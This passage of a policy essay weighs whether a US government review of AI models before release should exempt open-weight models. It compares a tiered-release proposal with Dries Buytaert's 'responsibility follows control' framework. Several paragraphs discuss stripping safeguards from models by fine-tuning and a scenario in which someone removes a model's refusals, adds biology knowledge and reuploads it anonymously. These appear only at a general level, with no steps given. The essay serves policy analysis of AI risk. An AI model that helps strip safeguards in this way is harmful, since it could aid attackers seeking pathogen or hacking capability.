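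Supporters of the exemption worry most about competition with China. The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* quotes Trump as saying that he did not want restrictions to leave the country "second to China". The Straits Times reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, opposed regulation more generally, saying that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. His objection has some merit against detailed rules for particular tests, but it is not a reason to limit a voluntary review to closed models.

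Reviewers can test an open-weight model with its safeguards already removed and find out what an attacker would get. This answers another objection, that testing such models is pointless because anyone can remove their safeguards. MacCarthy replies instead that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, for example by fine-tuning them. This weaker reply understates the difference between open and closed models, since a hosted service can detect the attempt and close the account.

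He also thinks the government could enforce a ban on a model that failed review. Most people download weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on the servers of large cloud companies, and American law applies to both. Like Civitai's ban on models of real people, such a ban would hinder casual users more than determined ones. It may still be worth having for models that help with hacking, but for those that could help someone make a pandemic pathogen, the review would have to happen before the weights are published.

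NTIA's "policymaking runway" offers a stronger argument for the exemption, because tests of the best closed models already show what open ones will be able to do some months later. But the same lag means the trigger for review could miss a dangerous open model. If an open-weight model matched the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview half a year after Mythos appeared, it would no longer be state of the art, so it might avoid review even without the exemption. Yet once it was released, attackers could run a model with that skill on their own machines. Review of open-weight models therefore needs a trigger based on a fixed level of dangerous capability, as well as a comparison with the best current model.

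The exemption also affects closed-weight developers. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, complained that a voluntary review of closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies. He wants Congress to pass a law creating a predictable process. MacCarthy and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both propose making such a process compulsory for open and closed models.

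### Release in tiers, or duties for whoever has control

*Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes that developers share a model more widely as the evidence of its safety improves, and publish the weights only when there is credible evidence that the risks are manageable. Government AI safety institutes would set thresholds and test models against specific threat scenarios. One possible format for the evidence is the safety case, which Britain's AISI has developed. A safety case consists of a precise claim that a system is safe enough, with the supporting evidence and reasoning.

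The think tank warned against a two-tier system in which closed models face rigorous scrutiny and equally capable open ones face very little. The warning was about Europe, but the American review has since created such a system.

Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing software Drupal, would start from the opposite default. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* sets out his proposal to allow publication and give each party duties for the choices it controls:

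- Model developers answer for training, testing and the decision to release.
- Hosting sites answer for checking where files come from and whether they are intact.
- Companies that build products answer for what the model can reach and which actions need a person's approval.
- Users answer for deliberate misuse.

He compares this to road safety, where manufacturers certify cars, drivers need licences and bars can lose theirs.

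Buytaert would let a government block a release only with clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, though he expected that one eventually would.

Both proposals rely on evidence about harm, but they differ on what to do when that evidence is incomplete. Suppose a new model might help trained biologists, but nobody has run a trial with them. The tiered system would keep the weights private until the evidence exists, while Buytaert's would let the developer publish. His default is reasonable for an ordinary product fault, which the manufacturer can correct. But the tiered system is safer when the possible harm is a pandemic, because the developer's decision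 may be the last one anybody can control, as Buytaert accepts.

### A foreign developer and an anonymous copy

A Chinese company with no office or assets in Europe or the United States could publish a powerful model on its own website. Under a tiered system, regulators could refuse the company access to the market until it showed that the model was safe. That would matter only if the company wanted European customers. Otherwise, it could ignore both the refusal and any fine, and the weights would still be available. MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China, which he thinks the United States could encourage by requiring safety tests for access to its market.

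Duties based on control would work better here against ordinary harms. Regulators could require local hosting sites to check the files and local companies to limit what the model can access in their products. But neither duty would affect an attacker who downloaded the model directly from China. Buytaert's second condition would probably rule out a ban too, because blocking local downloads would mostly shift them abroad.

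Suppose somebody downloads an approved model, removes its refusals, adds specialist biology knowledge and uploads the result under a false name. A tiered system helps only if the original tests included this kind of alteration, because the results might have led the developer to keep the weights private. No later tier can recall the weights once they are released. Under Buytaert's system, the person who altered the model is clearly responsible, but the police may never identify them. The hosting site can delete the file once someone reports it, but other people may have copies by then.

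An attacker who runs that copy at home uses no hosting company or commercial product. The people who still control a step of the pathway are outside the AI industry, such as the supplier that receives the attacker's order for DNA. Buytaert's list ends with users of AI, but his principle applies equally to that supplier, and a duty to screen orders would work even if no one knew who had altered the model.
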